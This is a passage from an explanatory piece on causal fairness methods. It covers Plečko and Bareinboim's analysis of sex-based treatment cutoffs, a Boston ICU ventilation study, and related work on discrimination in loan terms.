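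Suppose the doctors nevertheless decide that this indirect effect is unfair. They give each woman the severity of a man at the same rank and recalculate her benefit. The hospital then treats half of each sex, with cutoffs of about 0.71 for men and 0.29 for women. The number of patients saved by surgery rises from 5.6 to 8.8 per 100 women but falls from 19.4 to 14.4 per 100 men. With equal numbers of men and women, the total falls from 12.5 to 11.6 per 100 patients. The hospital has used sex directly to remove an indirect effect, and some men die who would have lived under the original policy. Few people would call that original policy unfair to women when the gap exists because women got better care earlier.

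The hospital could instead keep the actual benefits and set a separate cutoff for each sex to limit the gap in treatment rates. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that both methods select the same patients if the recalculation never reverses the order of two patients of the same sex and both methods allow the same gap.

They also apply the framework to 50,827 intensive care patients in Boston, 10.6 percent of whom received mechanical ventilation. Doctors ventilated men at a rate 2.2 percentage points higher than women, and 1.6 points of that gap were a direct effect of sex. Women were less likely than men to get a ventilator at every level of estimated benefit. Allocating the same number of ventilators by estimated benefit reduced the gap to 0.9 points, with a direct effect of 0.1. This direct effect remained because men seemed to benefit slightly more than women with the same age and clinical measurements.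 Calculating everyone's benefit as if they were male removed the direct effect and left a gap of 0.7 points.

In these data, most of the direct effect in doctors' decisions did not reflect differences in how much patients would benefit, and a hospital could remove that part without denying treatment to the patients who would gain most. Whether to permit the remaining 0.1 points hardly matters. But the benefit estimates are uncertain because they come from ordinary hospital records and use blood oxygen over the following three hours as the outcome. They also adjust for only a few measurements, so they could be wrong if doctors had other reasons for ventilating particular patients.

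Other work also judges the use of an attribute by its consequences. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) limits how much better a person's expected outcome may be because of the protected attribute. In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025), Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues study decisions with more than two options, such as the size, length and interest rate of a loan. They measure the direct effect of sex on these terms and how often a borrower's repayment would have changed under the terms offered to the other sex. They suggest that direct use may be acceptable in health care if it benefits the patient, but is undesirable in lending. Repayment alone would be a poor test of fairness to borrowers, since a woman who pays a higher interest rate because of her sex loses money even if she still repays on time.
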